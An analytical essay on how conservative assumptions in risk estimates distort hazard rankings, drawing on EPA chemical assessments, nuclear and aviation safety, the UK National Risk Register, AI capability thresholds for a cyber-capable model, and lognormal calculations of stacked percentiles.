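In 1988, Bruce Allen, Kenny Crump and Annette Shipp compared animal-based estimates with human data for 23 substances, which is the best available check on whether the errors cancel out. On average the two agreed fairly well, though some estimates were far too high and others far too low. Finkel expected critics to object to the sample, which left out all chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but with no evidence that they cause it in people. Animal tests are most likely to exaggerate the risks of those chemicals. The human data may have biased the comparison in the other direction, because they came mostly from small groups of relatively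 healthy workers and may have understated the risk to everyone else.

Agreement on average is not enough for a ranking, which goes wrong if some estimates are too high and others too low. The comparison also tested only the chemicals' potency, so it could not show whether cautious potency estimates make up for leaving out routes of exposure, such as showering.

These omissions differ from one hazard to another. Suppose two chemicals in tap water are equally dangerous to drink, and a cautious assumption multiplies both risk estimates by 10. The first evaporates easily, and breathing it in the shower adds nine times the risk of drinking it, so its estimate is exactly right. The second does not evaporate, so its estimate is ten times too high. The estimates are equal, although the first chemical is ten times as dangerous. Removing the cautious assumption would leave them equal, so the analyst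 has to include the risk from breathing in the first chemical to rank the two correctly.

A regulator can't trust an offset of this kind to rank hazards correctly unless the omissions are about the same size for each hazard. Omitting differences in susceptibility may roughly meet this condition if those differences are similar for all carcinogens, but omitting routes of exposure does not.

### Where Finkel agrees with the critics

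Finkel accepts that unequal conservatism puts risks in the wrong order, and calls it an "inescapable paradox" that uniform rules produce unequal conservatism. For example, assuming that somebody always lives at the site boundary may give one estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 10 chance. An official who sees only the two estimates can't tell which is which.

He also concedes that some cautious rules discourage research. If an agency always uses the study that gives the highest risk, another animal test can raise a company's risk estimate but never lower it, so the company has almost no reason to pay for one. Such a rule can also make the estimate rest entirely on a misleading result. For example, researchers had found a protein, apparently unique to male rats, that seemed essential to certain kidney tumours. For some substances, perhaps including unleaded petrol,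 the tumours may therefore be irrelevant to people, and the human risk may be zero.

Like Nichols and Zeckhauser, he would rather give officials the possible risks with their probabilities than a single number. He also recommends estimating the uncertainty in the ratio of two risks, because rankings can be wrong even when every estimate is a central one. He admits that such analyses are expensive, sometimes hard to explain and open to subtle manipulation.

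### Policy in the choice of estimate

*Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), by Latin, a law professor at Rutgers University, goes further than Finkel and argues that policy should openly influence which estimate an agency adopts. It notes that the estimates submitted to regulators for the sweetener saccharin varied by more than a millionfold. With a range that wide, the choice of estimate may determine whether the exposure counts as acceptable before any official has weighed the costs. Regulators can't reserve judgement when evidence is lacking, as scientists can, because doing nothing leaves people exposed and favours whoever benefits from the status quo.

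He suggested that an agency making the choice could consider how much priority the law gives to safety, whether an error could be catastrophic, and whether research is likely to settle the question soon. It might also consider the cost and delay of arguing over the same scientific issue for every new chemical.

Latin's main example is benzene, which Nichols and Zeckhauser had used to show that conservative assumptions exaggerate risk. In its 1984 decisions the EPA cautiously assumed that no dose was safe. But it averaged three studies of workers instead of using the one with the highest risk, took middle values for the workers' past exposure, and applied results from generally healthy white men to the whole population. It concluded that benzene from storage vessels and two types of chemical plant would together cause about one case of leukaemia every 13 years among the people most exposed,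 and it withdrew the rules it had proposed for these sources. Latin found no consistent logic in the EPA's choices and doubted that the officials who used the results knew how much the caution varied.

He also warned that claims of "good science" could hide political decisions. In 1982 John Todhunter, a senior EPA official, concluded that formaldehyde posed too little risk to need regulation. He had assumed, among other things, that low exposures were safe and that positive animal tests were not a fair indication of danger to people. The agency reopened the question after he left.

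Latin argues convincingly that choosing an estimate involves policy, but his solution would make hazards harder to compare. The Clean Air Act requires an "adequate" margin of safety for common pollutants and an "ample" one for hazardous pollutants. If analysts build those margins into their estimates, an official can't tell whether a hazardous pollutant ranks higher because it is more dangerous or because Congress wanted more caution. Latin also complained that assessors list factors that might offset each other without estimating the size of each, a criticism that also applies to Finkel's defence of caution as a substitute for missing pathways.

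### The split of 1994 and later guidance

In 1990 Congress ordered the National Academy of Sciences to review the EPA's methods. The academy's committee could not agree on how the agency should choose and replace its default assumptions, which it uses when it lacks data on a particular chemical. Its 1994 report therefore included two appendices with opposing views.

Finkel argued for "plausible conservatism" in the National Academies appendix that uses the airport example. He proposed that scientists first rule out implausible models, and that the EPA then use whichever remaining model gave the highest risk estimates. The agency would switch to a less cautious model only when knowledgeable scientists generally agreed that the evidence had ruled out the default. This rule was meant to stop the agency from changing its assumptions whenever someone proposed a new theory.

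His opponents replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* (1994). They accepted cautious defaults as a starting point but thought this standard would keep out good evidence and discourage research. For formaldehyde at 1 part per million, the default method gave an upper limit on cancer risk of 1.6 percent. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the DNA of rats lowered this to 0.28 percent, and similar measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033 percent, almost 50 times lower than the default figure.

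They also gave their own version of the airport trip, in which a traveller would want to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20 percent chance of traffic adding another 10 to 30, and that the chance of the drive taking over an hour is below 5 percent. She could then choose her own margin. Finkel answered that officials can't choose a sensible margin unless analysts have first studied the high end of the range. Multiplying every central estimate by the same safety factor would be too cautious for some hazards and not cautious enough for others. Both appendices supported describing the uncertainty in detailed assessments, and they differed mainly on what to do when scientists have rival theories.

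On ranking, Finkel's position was close to that of Nichols and Zeckhauser. He recommended keeping the degree of caution explicit and roughly constant across assessments, and producing additional central estimates "for use in ranking exercises only". He accepted weighting rival biological theories by subjective probabilities in these estimates, although he opposed averaging theories for other purposes. He also warned that when averages and upper bounds give opposite rankings, as they did for the road junctions and the chemical, neither ranking alone is correct.

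Official guidance moved towards fuller descriptions of uncertainty. In guidance reprinted in the 1994 report, the EPA had already asked analysts to state their confidence in their data and methods, and had called for risk assessments more comparable across its programmes. After the report came out, the EPA reaffirmed these principles and added that managers need to understand an assessment's strengths and limitations. The EPA (1996) then proposed new cancer guidelines that it said addressed the committee's recommendations.

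In 2007, the agency described its practice in answers to another committee, printed in the National Academies' *Environmental Protection Agency Program and Region Responses to Questions from the Committee*. For hazardous air pollutants, the air office began with simple, cautious assumptions to find the sources that might matter. It usually made a more refined assessment before ordering new controls. Refining the assessment first keeps some unnecessary caution out of the final decision. But even the refined assessments generally used upper confidence limits for cancer potency, and their probability calculations covered only some aspects of exposure, such as people's daily activities.

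The same office saw no need for the traditional safety factors when it assessed common pollutants such as ozone, because it had extensive human data for them. Anyone who compared its figures for ozone and a hazardous pollutant would therefore still have been comparing estimates with different degrees of caution.

The 2025 executive order's limits on overly precautionary assumptions should exclude much of what Finkel calls gratuitous, but people could still disagree about whether an upper confidence limit is overly precautionary or merely prudent.

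## The case for worst-case limits in pass-or-fail decisions

Finkel and his critics were arguing about estimates that officials used both to set limits and to compare hazards. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, would instead use pessimistic estimates to set limits and best estimates to compare hazards. Nuclear engineers already use both kinds of estimate for the same plant.

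### What a pass means

In deterministic safety analysis, a pessimistic method, engineers choose a small number of severe but credible accidents and check whether a nuclear plant would stay within fixed limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature. They don't estimate how likely each accident is. In one standard case, they assume a sudden breach in the reactor's cooling system and, at the same time, the worst single failure of a safety system. The emergency cooling must still prevent damage to the core.

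Suppose the fuel has to stay below 1,200°C (the temperatures here are invented). If a pessimistic calculation gives a peak of 1,100°C, the plant passes, and it would also pass under milder assumptions, so nobody has to agree on how mild the real conditions would be. If the calculation gives 1,300°C, the plant fails, but a realistic peak might be 700°C or 1,290°C, so the engineers know only that they haven't shown the plant to be safe.

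They can't use the result to rank plants either. Of two plants that fail, the one with the hotter fuel may be less dangerous because its pipes may be far less likely to break. A pass covers only the accidents that somebody chose to test.

### Nuclear power after 1975

Nuclear safety analysis was traditionally deterministic until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first to apply probabilities systematically. Its analysts used event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They combined these with fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the component failures that could cause it.

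Four years later, a chain of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. According to Touzet and colleagues, the new probabilistic methods were well suited to accidents of this kind, which deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. Probabilistic analysis became much more influential after the accident, partly because it helped engineers find the largest contributors to risk and spend safety money on those.

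A hypothetical plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor after a pipe breaks. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100, so both fail by chance about 1 time in 10,000. But 1 time in 1,000, an operator misreads the instruments and switches both pumps off. The plant still passes the deterministic test, because if one pump fails, the other is enough.

The branches add up to about 11 cooling failures in 10,000, and the operator causes 10 of them. A third pump would prevent about one failure, while clearer instruments might prevent most of the operator's 10. The plant passes the test with either improvement or with neither, so the test result doesn't show which one is better.

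Modern probabilistic studies of reactors estimate how often the core will be damaged, how likely radioactive material is to escape, and what it would do to people and the environment. Regulators still require deterministic tests. The probabilities come from past records, component tests and expert judgement, and any of these can be wrong. The deterministic tests provide a minimum standard that doesn't depend on those probabilities.

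Aviation uses a similar mixture. Manufacturers must show that an aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst point during take-off, however rare that is. From the late 1990s, the industry added a requirement to identify hazards and estimate their likelihood and severity, because complying with design rules was not enough to prevent accidents that involved people, procedures and machines together. The International Civil Aviation Organization made this approach an international standard in 2013.

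In cybersecurity, the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates how severe a software flaw is and largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit it in a particular network. Insurers have pushed for models that estimate expected losses in dollars instead. Touzet and colleagues also looked at finance and submarines, and concluded that all five industries combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. Their survey is good evidence that the two approaches can coexist, but weaker evidence that combining them made these industries safer, because many other things improved over the same decades.

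### Capability thresholds for AI

Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, but they think the deterministic half will be hard to copy. Nuclear engineers can use physical laws to calculate how hot the fuel will get, but AI developers have no such way to predict how a system will behave in conditions they haven't tested. Their closest equivalent to a pass-or-fail limit is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards.

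OpenAI published its set of thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing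 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra did meet it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September finding had much more evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but the model might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had been made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are impressive, but the published examples cover only a few systems and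 the threshold refers to "many".

OpenAI needed far less evidence for the August decision. Finkel's argument about the two kinds of error helps explain why that was reasonable. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, a developer should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 100. An unnecessary pause of a few weeks does fairly little harm, so it makes sense to start one on weak evidence. A developer may also have good reason to act on weaker evidence for one hazard than for another, if mistakes about the first would be worse.

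But this makes the levels unsuitable for ranking hazards. Suppose a developer labels a model "High" for both biology and cyber. The developer has demonstrated the cyber capability, but it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has reached the biology threshold and applies that label as a precaution. The cyber label is then almost certain to be correct, while the biology label is probably wrong. Even two demonstrated capabilities at the same level need not cause equal harm, since capability is only one input to the risk.

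OpenAI's wording has varied in this way. It "treated" a model released in February 2026 as High in cybersecurity, but later wrote that it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical. In June 2025, it announced extra safeguards for biology when its models were only approaching the High threshold. A reader who saw only the levels could not tell which were based on findings and which on caution. The posts of 7 August and 1 September give evidence only for cybersecurity, so they can't show whether OpenAI requires the same proof for its other hazards.

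The "cannot rule out" standard discourages research less than the EPA's use of the most sensitive animal did, because better tests of an AI model can rule out a hazard as well as confirm it. This gives the developer a reason to run them. Until the developer does, the hazards with the poorest tests will tend to receive the most cautious labels, much as the least understood chemicals did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, but OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it, and it decided that they did. Part of the case was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an average over test cases, and it can't guarantee that the most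 capable attacker would fail. The overall decision was therefore less like a reactor test than the threshold alone was.

### Britain's reasonable worst cases

The British government deliberately uses worst cases to compare risks. In its classified National Security Risk Assessment, each department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for the risks it is responsible for, then estimates the scenario's likelihood and impact. The public version is the National Risk Register. A scenario generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included. In a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office explained that it wanted to avoid comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, which is a form of unequal conservatism.

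The attempt failed for infectious diseases. In the 2019 assessment, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, while an outbreak of a new non-influenza disease would kill 200. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the two scenarios rested on opposite assumptions about mitigation. The influenza scenario left out all countermeasures because their effect would be hard to predict. The other scenario, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, assumed that basic contact tracing would control the disease. Some of the 4,100-fold difference was real, since SARS spread much less easily than influenza, but the figures can't show how much.

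The ranking may have been right, since the Inquiry accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. It concluded that the more serious mistake was having no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, which recent outbreaks had made foreseeable. The choice of mitigations also suffered. If a scenario excludes every countermeasure, its death toll is the same whether or not the country can test people and trace their contacts, so officials can't use it to work out what testing and tracing are worth. The Inquiry found that planners had concentrated on coping with illness and death and paid too little attention to testing, tracing and isolation.

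It is also easy to combine a worst case with the wrong probability. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The same briefing gave the worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year, which would be the expected toll only if every pandemic were as bad as the worst case.

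In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method, including how to keep scenarios consistent across risks as different as attacks, accidents and long-term problems (Royal Academy of Engineering, *NSRA Methodology Review*, 2023). Some people the academy consulted likened the exercise to "comparing apples and oranges". The academy's *Building resilience* reports that confidence in the likelihoods varied widely. Officials could estimate the likelihood of floods from long records, but had much less evidence for attacks.

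The academy also warned that a single scenario can hide the combined risk from all the other forms an event might take. Suppose two hazards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 1,000 people, an expected toll of one death a year. The first never causes a smaller event, but the second also has a 1 in 10 chance per year of killing 50 people, which adds five expected deaths a year. A register that records only the worst case ranks them equally, although the second kills six times as many people on average.

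The academy, and later the Inquiry, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, which would give planners something closer to the curve that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. The academy also wanted likelihood to have less influence on priorities, because officials can't assess it with equal confidence for every risk, and the Inquiry agreed. That is sensible for deciding which emergencies a country should be able to handle, but harder to accept for comparing hazards. If officials ranked spending by impact alone, the order would depend on how bad a case each department had been willing to consider.

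Too much attention to the worst case can also distort decisions during an emergency. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*, former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill said that the government had been slow to act early in the Covid outbreak and had focused too much on whether the worst case would occur and not enough on what was likely to happen.

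The government has changed some of this. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register*, the 2023 register included variations on some scenarios and moved long-term risks such as AI and climate change elsewhere. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, still thought the pandemic figures looked too low and seemed to be based on influenza.

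For the UK's 2026 National Risk Register, officials judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of attacks over two, because attackers change their behaviour more quickly. Two threats with the same annual chance can therefore get different scores, even though, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), standard scales let users "compare different threats accurately". If a flood and an attack each have a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, the flood has a chance of almost 10 percent over five years and scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood, while the attack has a chance of about 4 percent over two years and scores 3. The government assesses AI by a separate method for long-term risks, so the register's chart can't be used to compare AI as a whole with a pandemic.

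### When stopping is also dangerous

A pass-or-fail test is most useful when not proceeding is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, objected that there is often no safe alternative. He criticized a strong form of the precautionary principle, under which anyone whose activity might cause harm must prove it safe, and governments must regulate even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He argued that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction also create risks, so the principle forbids them too.

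If a regulator rejects a reactor and a coal plant runs instead, people will breathe its smoke. The coal plant might also fail a worst-case test, and so might a power cut. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit they never had, and they tend to assume that nature is safer than new technology.

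His objection applies to Astra. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. If so, withholding Astra could leave a flaw unfixed that someone later uses in a serious attack. OpenAI also warned that safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

The best reply is that failing a test need not lead to a ban. Engineers can change a reactor that fails, and a developer can add safeguards or restrict access. OpenAI, for example, planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Failure then often means a delay or some inconvenience. Sunstein himself accepts that it can be sensible to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. If one option could cause an irreversible catastrophe and the others would bring only modest, recoverable losses, a worst-case limit does favour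 avoiding the first.

This reply doesn't work if stopping could also be catastrophic. It also doesn't help a regulator who can afford to fix only one of two hazards that fail their tests. She has to estimate how likely each harm is and how much of it each fix would prevent. She needs the same kind of estimate to decide how strict the limit should be, because a limit that keeps out safe reactors may cause more deaths than it prevents.

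## How far unequal caution can reorder hazards

Finkel agreed with Nichols and Zeckhauser that unequal caution can put hazards in the wrong order, but he thought an arithmetic mistake had led some critics to exaggerate how extreme stacked estimates were. A calculation can settle much of this disagreement.

The factors of 32 and 35,000 from the original debate measure different things. The first is how many times the expected risk an estimate becomes when five inputs are doubled. The second, for the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, is the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest. The highest assumes that risk is proportional to dose, scales by surface area and uses a study of mice, while the lowest assumes that risk falls faster than dose, scales by body weight and uses a study of rats.

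A range like this doesn't show how much the highest estimate overstates the risk. Suppose the three choices matter equally, so that each changes the estimate by a factor of about 33, and the high option has a 50 percent chance of being right each time. The expected value at each step is then halfway between 1 and 33, or 17. The high option is 1.9 times that, so choosing it all three times gives an estimate only about 7 times the expected risk. If the high option has just a 10 percent chance at each step, the expected value is 4.2, and the resulting estimate is nearly 500 times the expected risk. An estimate can be at most 1/p times the expected value, where p is the probability that the estimate is right. That limit is 8 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

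### Several 95th percentiles in a row

Suppose a risk is the product of n independent lognormal factors with the same sigma. On a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645 × sigma above its median. If an analyst uses the 95th percentile for every factor, the logarithm of the product is n × 1.645 × sigma above its median.

The uncertainty in the product grows more slowly than this, because a high error in one factor often offsets a low error in another. The standard deviation of its logarithm is only √n × sigma. The stacked estimate is therefore

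(n × 1.645 × sigma) / (√n × sigma) = 1.645 × √n

standard deviations above the median. With three factors, this normal score is 2.85, which is the 99.8th percentile. Sigma has dropped out, so the percentile is the same whether the factors are slightly or extremely uncertain.

The size of the exaggeration does depend on sigma. The mean of each factor is exp(sigma²/2) times its median, where exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x. The stacked estimate exceeds the mean of the product by a factor of

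exp(n × (1.645 × sigma − sigma²/2))

| Factors at their 95th percentile | Chance that the true product is higher | Chance that every factor is higher | Estimate ÷ mean, sigma 0.5 | Estimate ÷ mean, sigma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 | 8.1 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million | 33 | 306 |

When sigma is 0.5, the 95th percentile of a factor is almost exactly twice its mean, so the last row nearly matches the example of five doubled factors. Exaggerations of this size do occur. Viscusi and colleagues found a 27-fold gap at Superfund sites, which is close to the result for three factors with a sigma of 1.

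The third column shows the mistake that Finkel criticised, which is to treat the chance that every factor is too low as the chance that the whole estimate is too low. Some critics had reasoned that if each of five factors has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the estimate has a chance of 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3 million. But the estimate can also be too low when only some of the factors are. For example, two factors with medians of 1 and sigmas of 1 each have a 95th percentile of 5.2, so the stacked estimate is 27. If the true values are 10 and 3, the true product is 30, which exceeds the estimate even though the second factor is well below its 95th percentile.

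Finkel contrasted the critics' 1 in 3 million with a correct figure of about 1 in 500, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the first figure is for five factors and the second is for three. For three factors, the shortcut gives 1 in 8,000 and the correct answer is 1 in 460. For five, the shortcut is wrong by a factor of almost 400. Finkel was right about the method, but the correct result for five factors is still extremely cautious. That result also doesn't measure the size of the exaggeration, which is what can change a ranking.

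### When stacking exaggerates less

The table assumes all the factors are equally uncertain. If one is much more uncertain than the others, stacking 95th percentiles raises the product's percentile less. With sigmas of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, for example, three 95th percentiles put the product at its 99th percentile, compared with the 99.8th when the sigmas are equal.

Correlation has a larger effect. Finkel notes that an assessor who misses an indirect route of exposure may underestimate both the concentration of a chemical and the number of people exposed to it. When factors tend to be high together, the mean of their product rises, but the stacked estimate stays the same. For three factors, each with a sigma of 1, the stacked estimate is 31 times the mean if the factors are independent, 7 times if the correlation between each pair of logarithms is 0.5, and 1.5 times if the logarithms are perfectly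 correlated.

A probability can't be above 1, so if the chance of getting into a computer network is really 0.4, an analyst can overstate it by at most a factor of 2.5. The lognormal has no such limit, so it can exaggerate the effect of stacking in a chain of fairly likely steps. It works better for very small probabilities and for quantities such as the number of people exposed.

Finally, extreme uncertainty makes a cautious estimate less of an exaggeration, at least compared with the mean. For a single lognormal factor, the 95th percentile is at most 3.9 times the mean, and it reaches that point when sigma is 1.645. Beyond this, the mean catches up and can overtake it, as Belzer conceded. The two are equal when

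sigma²/2 = 1.645 × sigma

which gives a sigma of 3.29. For a product of independent factors, the relevant figure is the total sigma, √n × sigma. Three factors are enough to pass 3.29 if each has a sigma of 2, while factors with a sigma of 1 would need a chain of eleven.

Finkel gives an example with three factors, each uncertain by a "factor of 100" in either direction. By his definition, each factor has a sigma of 2.3, so their product has a sigma of about 4. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives an estimate 30 times the mean of the product, while multiplying the three 90th percentiles gives one only about 2.5 times the mean. The 95th percentile of the product itself, however, is only a quarter of the mean. An official who chose it would have a 5 percent chance of being too low, yet would understate the mean harm by a factor of four.

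Finkel's example shows that a 95th percentile need not be far above the average, but this result depends heavily on the lognormal shape. In the example, 99 percent of the mean comes from the highest 5 percent of possible values. Analysts rarely have data on values that high, and some of them may be physically impossible.

### When the order changes

Suppose hazard A is really more dangerous than hazard B. Their estimates will be in the wrong order if

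overstatement of B / overstatement of A > true risk of A / true risk of B

For the substances A and B in the earlier example, the left side is 10/2 = 5 and the right side is 2, so the order changes. In the dispute over leaded petrol, the order stayed the same because the estimates for lead and benzene differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

When two hazards' estimated risks are closer, a disagreement over details can be enough to reverse their ranking. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that two EPA analysts thought the agency's benzene estimate was four times too high. In their view, it understated some workers' exposure and included deaths it should have left out. A doctor hired by the industry thought it was ten times too high, because the agency had underestimated one group's ordinary risk of the disease. All of them used the same basic model and the same data. If the doctor was right,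 the agency's estimate would have ranked benzene above any accurately estimated hazard up to ten times as dangerous.

Stacking cautious values can produce much larger reversals. If hazard A has two uncertain factors, each with a sigma of 0.5, and hazard B has five, each with a sigma of 1, an analyst who uses the 95th percentile for every factor overstates A's expected harm about 4-fold and B's about 306-fold. The two hazards would then tie in her estimates even if A's expected harm were about 76 times B's.

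If A causes 50 deaths a year on average and B causes 1, the stacked estimates are about 202 and 306. B ranks first, although there is only about a 1 in 230 chance that it is really the larger risk. The analyst followed the same rule at every step for both hazards, so the reversal comes from B's longer chain and poorer evidence, which is the situation that worried Nichols and Zeckhauser.

She can avoid most of this distortion and still be cautious if she first works out the full distribution of each risk, for example by simulation, and only then takes the 95th percentile. This gives 2.5 times the mean for A and 3.2 times for B. The distortion falls from a factor of 76 to 1.3, and A is again far ahead.

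Taking the 95th percentile only at the end can still distort the ranking. A lognormal hazard's 95th percentile can be up to 3.9 times its mean, but it is almost equal to the mean if the hazard is well measured. This difference can reverse the order of two hazards whose means are within a factor of 3.9, such as the chemical and the road junctions at the start. If a hazard's total sigma is above 3.29, its 95th percentile falls below its mean, so this method can also rank the most uncertain hazards too low.

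Another problem with stacking is that the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the model. Suppose a single step has a sigma of 1, so its 95th percentile is 5.2 times its median. If an analyst splits it into two independent steps, each with a sigma of 0.71, the total uncertainty is the same, but multiplying the two 95th percentiles gives 10 times the median. With four steps it gives 27 times. The hazard then looks five times as bad only because the analyst modelled it in more detail. This matters for AI risk models because an analyst might divide a biological attack into many more steps than a simple fraud.

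### Assumptions that cancel

Some caution does no harm to a ranking. If two risks share a factor, the factor disappears from their ratio:

(shared factor × rest of A) / (shared factor × rest of B) = rest of A / rest of B

Suppose two pollutants come from the same chimney and behave the same way in the air. If a model overstates both concentrations by a factor of 10, both cancer estimates will be ten times too high, but their order will be right. An analyst comparing only these two pollutants needn't spend money improving the model, but she would need to if she wanted to compare either one with road accidents or with the cost of a filter.

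Applying the same rule to two hazards can still change their ranking. The EPA's rule of scaling by surface area, for example, raises estimates about twice as much with mouse data as with rat data. If scaling by body weight were correct, a chemical tested on mice would look about twice as bad as an equally dangerous one tested on rats. A factor also has to multiply the whole of each risk to cancel out of the comparison. An assumption about how much tap water people drink will not cancel if they also breathe in one of the chemicals in the shower.

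### The chance of a wrong order

Finkel warned that removing unequal caution does not guarantee a correct ranking. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* notes the related, well-known analytical difficulty of comparing best estimates when the distributions behind them differ in shape or variability.

For two lognormal risks, the chance of a wrong order is easy to calculate. The ratio of the risks is also lognormal, provided their logarithms are jointly normal, so the calculation needs only one normal score:

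z = ln(median of A / median of B) / √(a² + b² − 2rab)

Here, a and b are the total sigmas of the two risks, and r is the correlation between their logarithms. The chance that A is larger than B is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If A has twice the median of B, both sigmas are 1 and the risks are independent, then z = 0.693/1.414 = 0.49. A then has a 69 percent chance of being larger, which leaves a 31 percent chance that the order is wrong.

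| Median of A ÷ median of B | Sigma of each risk | Correlation | Chance that B is really larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 14% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 21% |

Correlation makes the ranking more certain because shared errors cancel. The correlation of 0.8 in the second row could come from a common factor, such as an air pollution model, that accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the logarithm of each risk. An analyst who simulates the two risks separately and then compares their ranges will underestimate how certain the ranking is. Using the same draw of the shared factor for both risks in each run of the simulation avoids this error.

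The risk that is more likely to be larger may not be the one that is larger on average. Return to hazard A with its two factors and hazard B with its five, but suppose that their expected values are equal. There is then an 83 percent chance that A is larger, because most of B's average comes from a small chance that it is very bad. If B's expected value were five times A's, A would still be the larger risk with a probability of about 61 percent. An official therefore needs to know which question a ranking answers. (The choice between mean and median raises the same problem.)

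### Peanut butter and apple juice

The dispute over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, shows how uncertain such a ratio can be. In 1989, *60 Minutes* and other media reported that Alar might cause cancer. According to University of Washington Magazine's *Risky business*, apple sales plunged and Washington state's apple industry lost $130 million. Eaton, who had chaired the science advisory board of the state's Department of Ecology, estimated that juice from treated apples was about as dangerous as chlorinated tap water. He also warned that any estimate of the actual risk from Alar depended on many uncertain assumptions.

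Some people tried to put the danger of Alar in apple juice in perspective by comparing it with aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen produced by mould. They claimed that aflatoxin in peanut butter was 18 times worse. Finkel (1995) tested this claim with a Monte Carlo simulation in *Toward less misleading comparisons of uncertain risks*. The plausible ratios ranged from nearly 400 to 1, with aflatoxin more dangerous, to nearly 40 to 1, with Alar more dangerous. The figure of 18 was within this range, but the best estimates were much closer to 1 to 1.

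The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is a ratio of about 3 to 1. If the ratio is lognormal and the range covers the middle 90 percent of its distribution, aflatoxin has about a 65 percent chance of being worse. If the range covers the middle 99 percent, the chance is about 73 percent. Both figures are rough, but either way the evidence for the claimed order is weak. The simulation doesn't show that Alar was the greater danger or that the alarm about apples was justified.

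The example counts against both sides of the older debate. The ratio of 18 came from dividing one arbitrary point estimate by another, so it gave consumers far too much confidence that their peanut butter was worse than their apple juice. But publishing a cautious estimate for Alar alone would not have helped them compare the two risks. Finkel argued that critics of risk comparisons had concentrated on differences in kind, such as whether one risk is voluntary, and had taken for granted that scientists could at least determine which risk was numerically larger. He thought that assumption was often wrong, but he did not conclude that people should stop comparing risks.

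### Rankings that governments have used

Calculations show that unequal caution can reorder hazards, but it is harder to find out how often it has changed an actual list. In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, which ranked environmental problems by the danger they posed. Many states and cities then ran similar projects. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, combined 39 of the resulting rankings of risks to human health: 20 from states, 10 from the EPA's regional offices, and the rest from national, territorial and local projects.

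No two projects used the same list of problems. The EPA, for example, ranked three groups of outdoor air pollutants separately, while Vermont ranked outdoor air pollution as a single problem. Konisky merged the problems into broad categories and converted every ranking to high, medium or low. He then scored each category twice, once by the rating of its worst component (the "highest" rule) and once by the average rating of all its components (the "average" rule).

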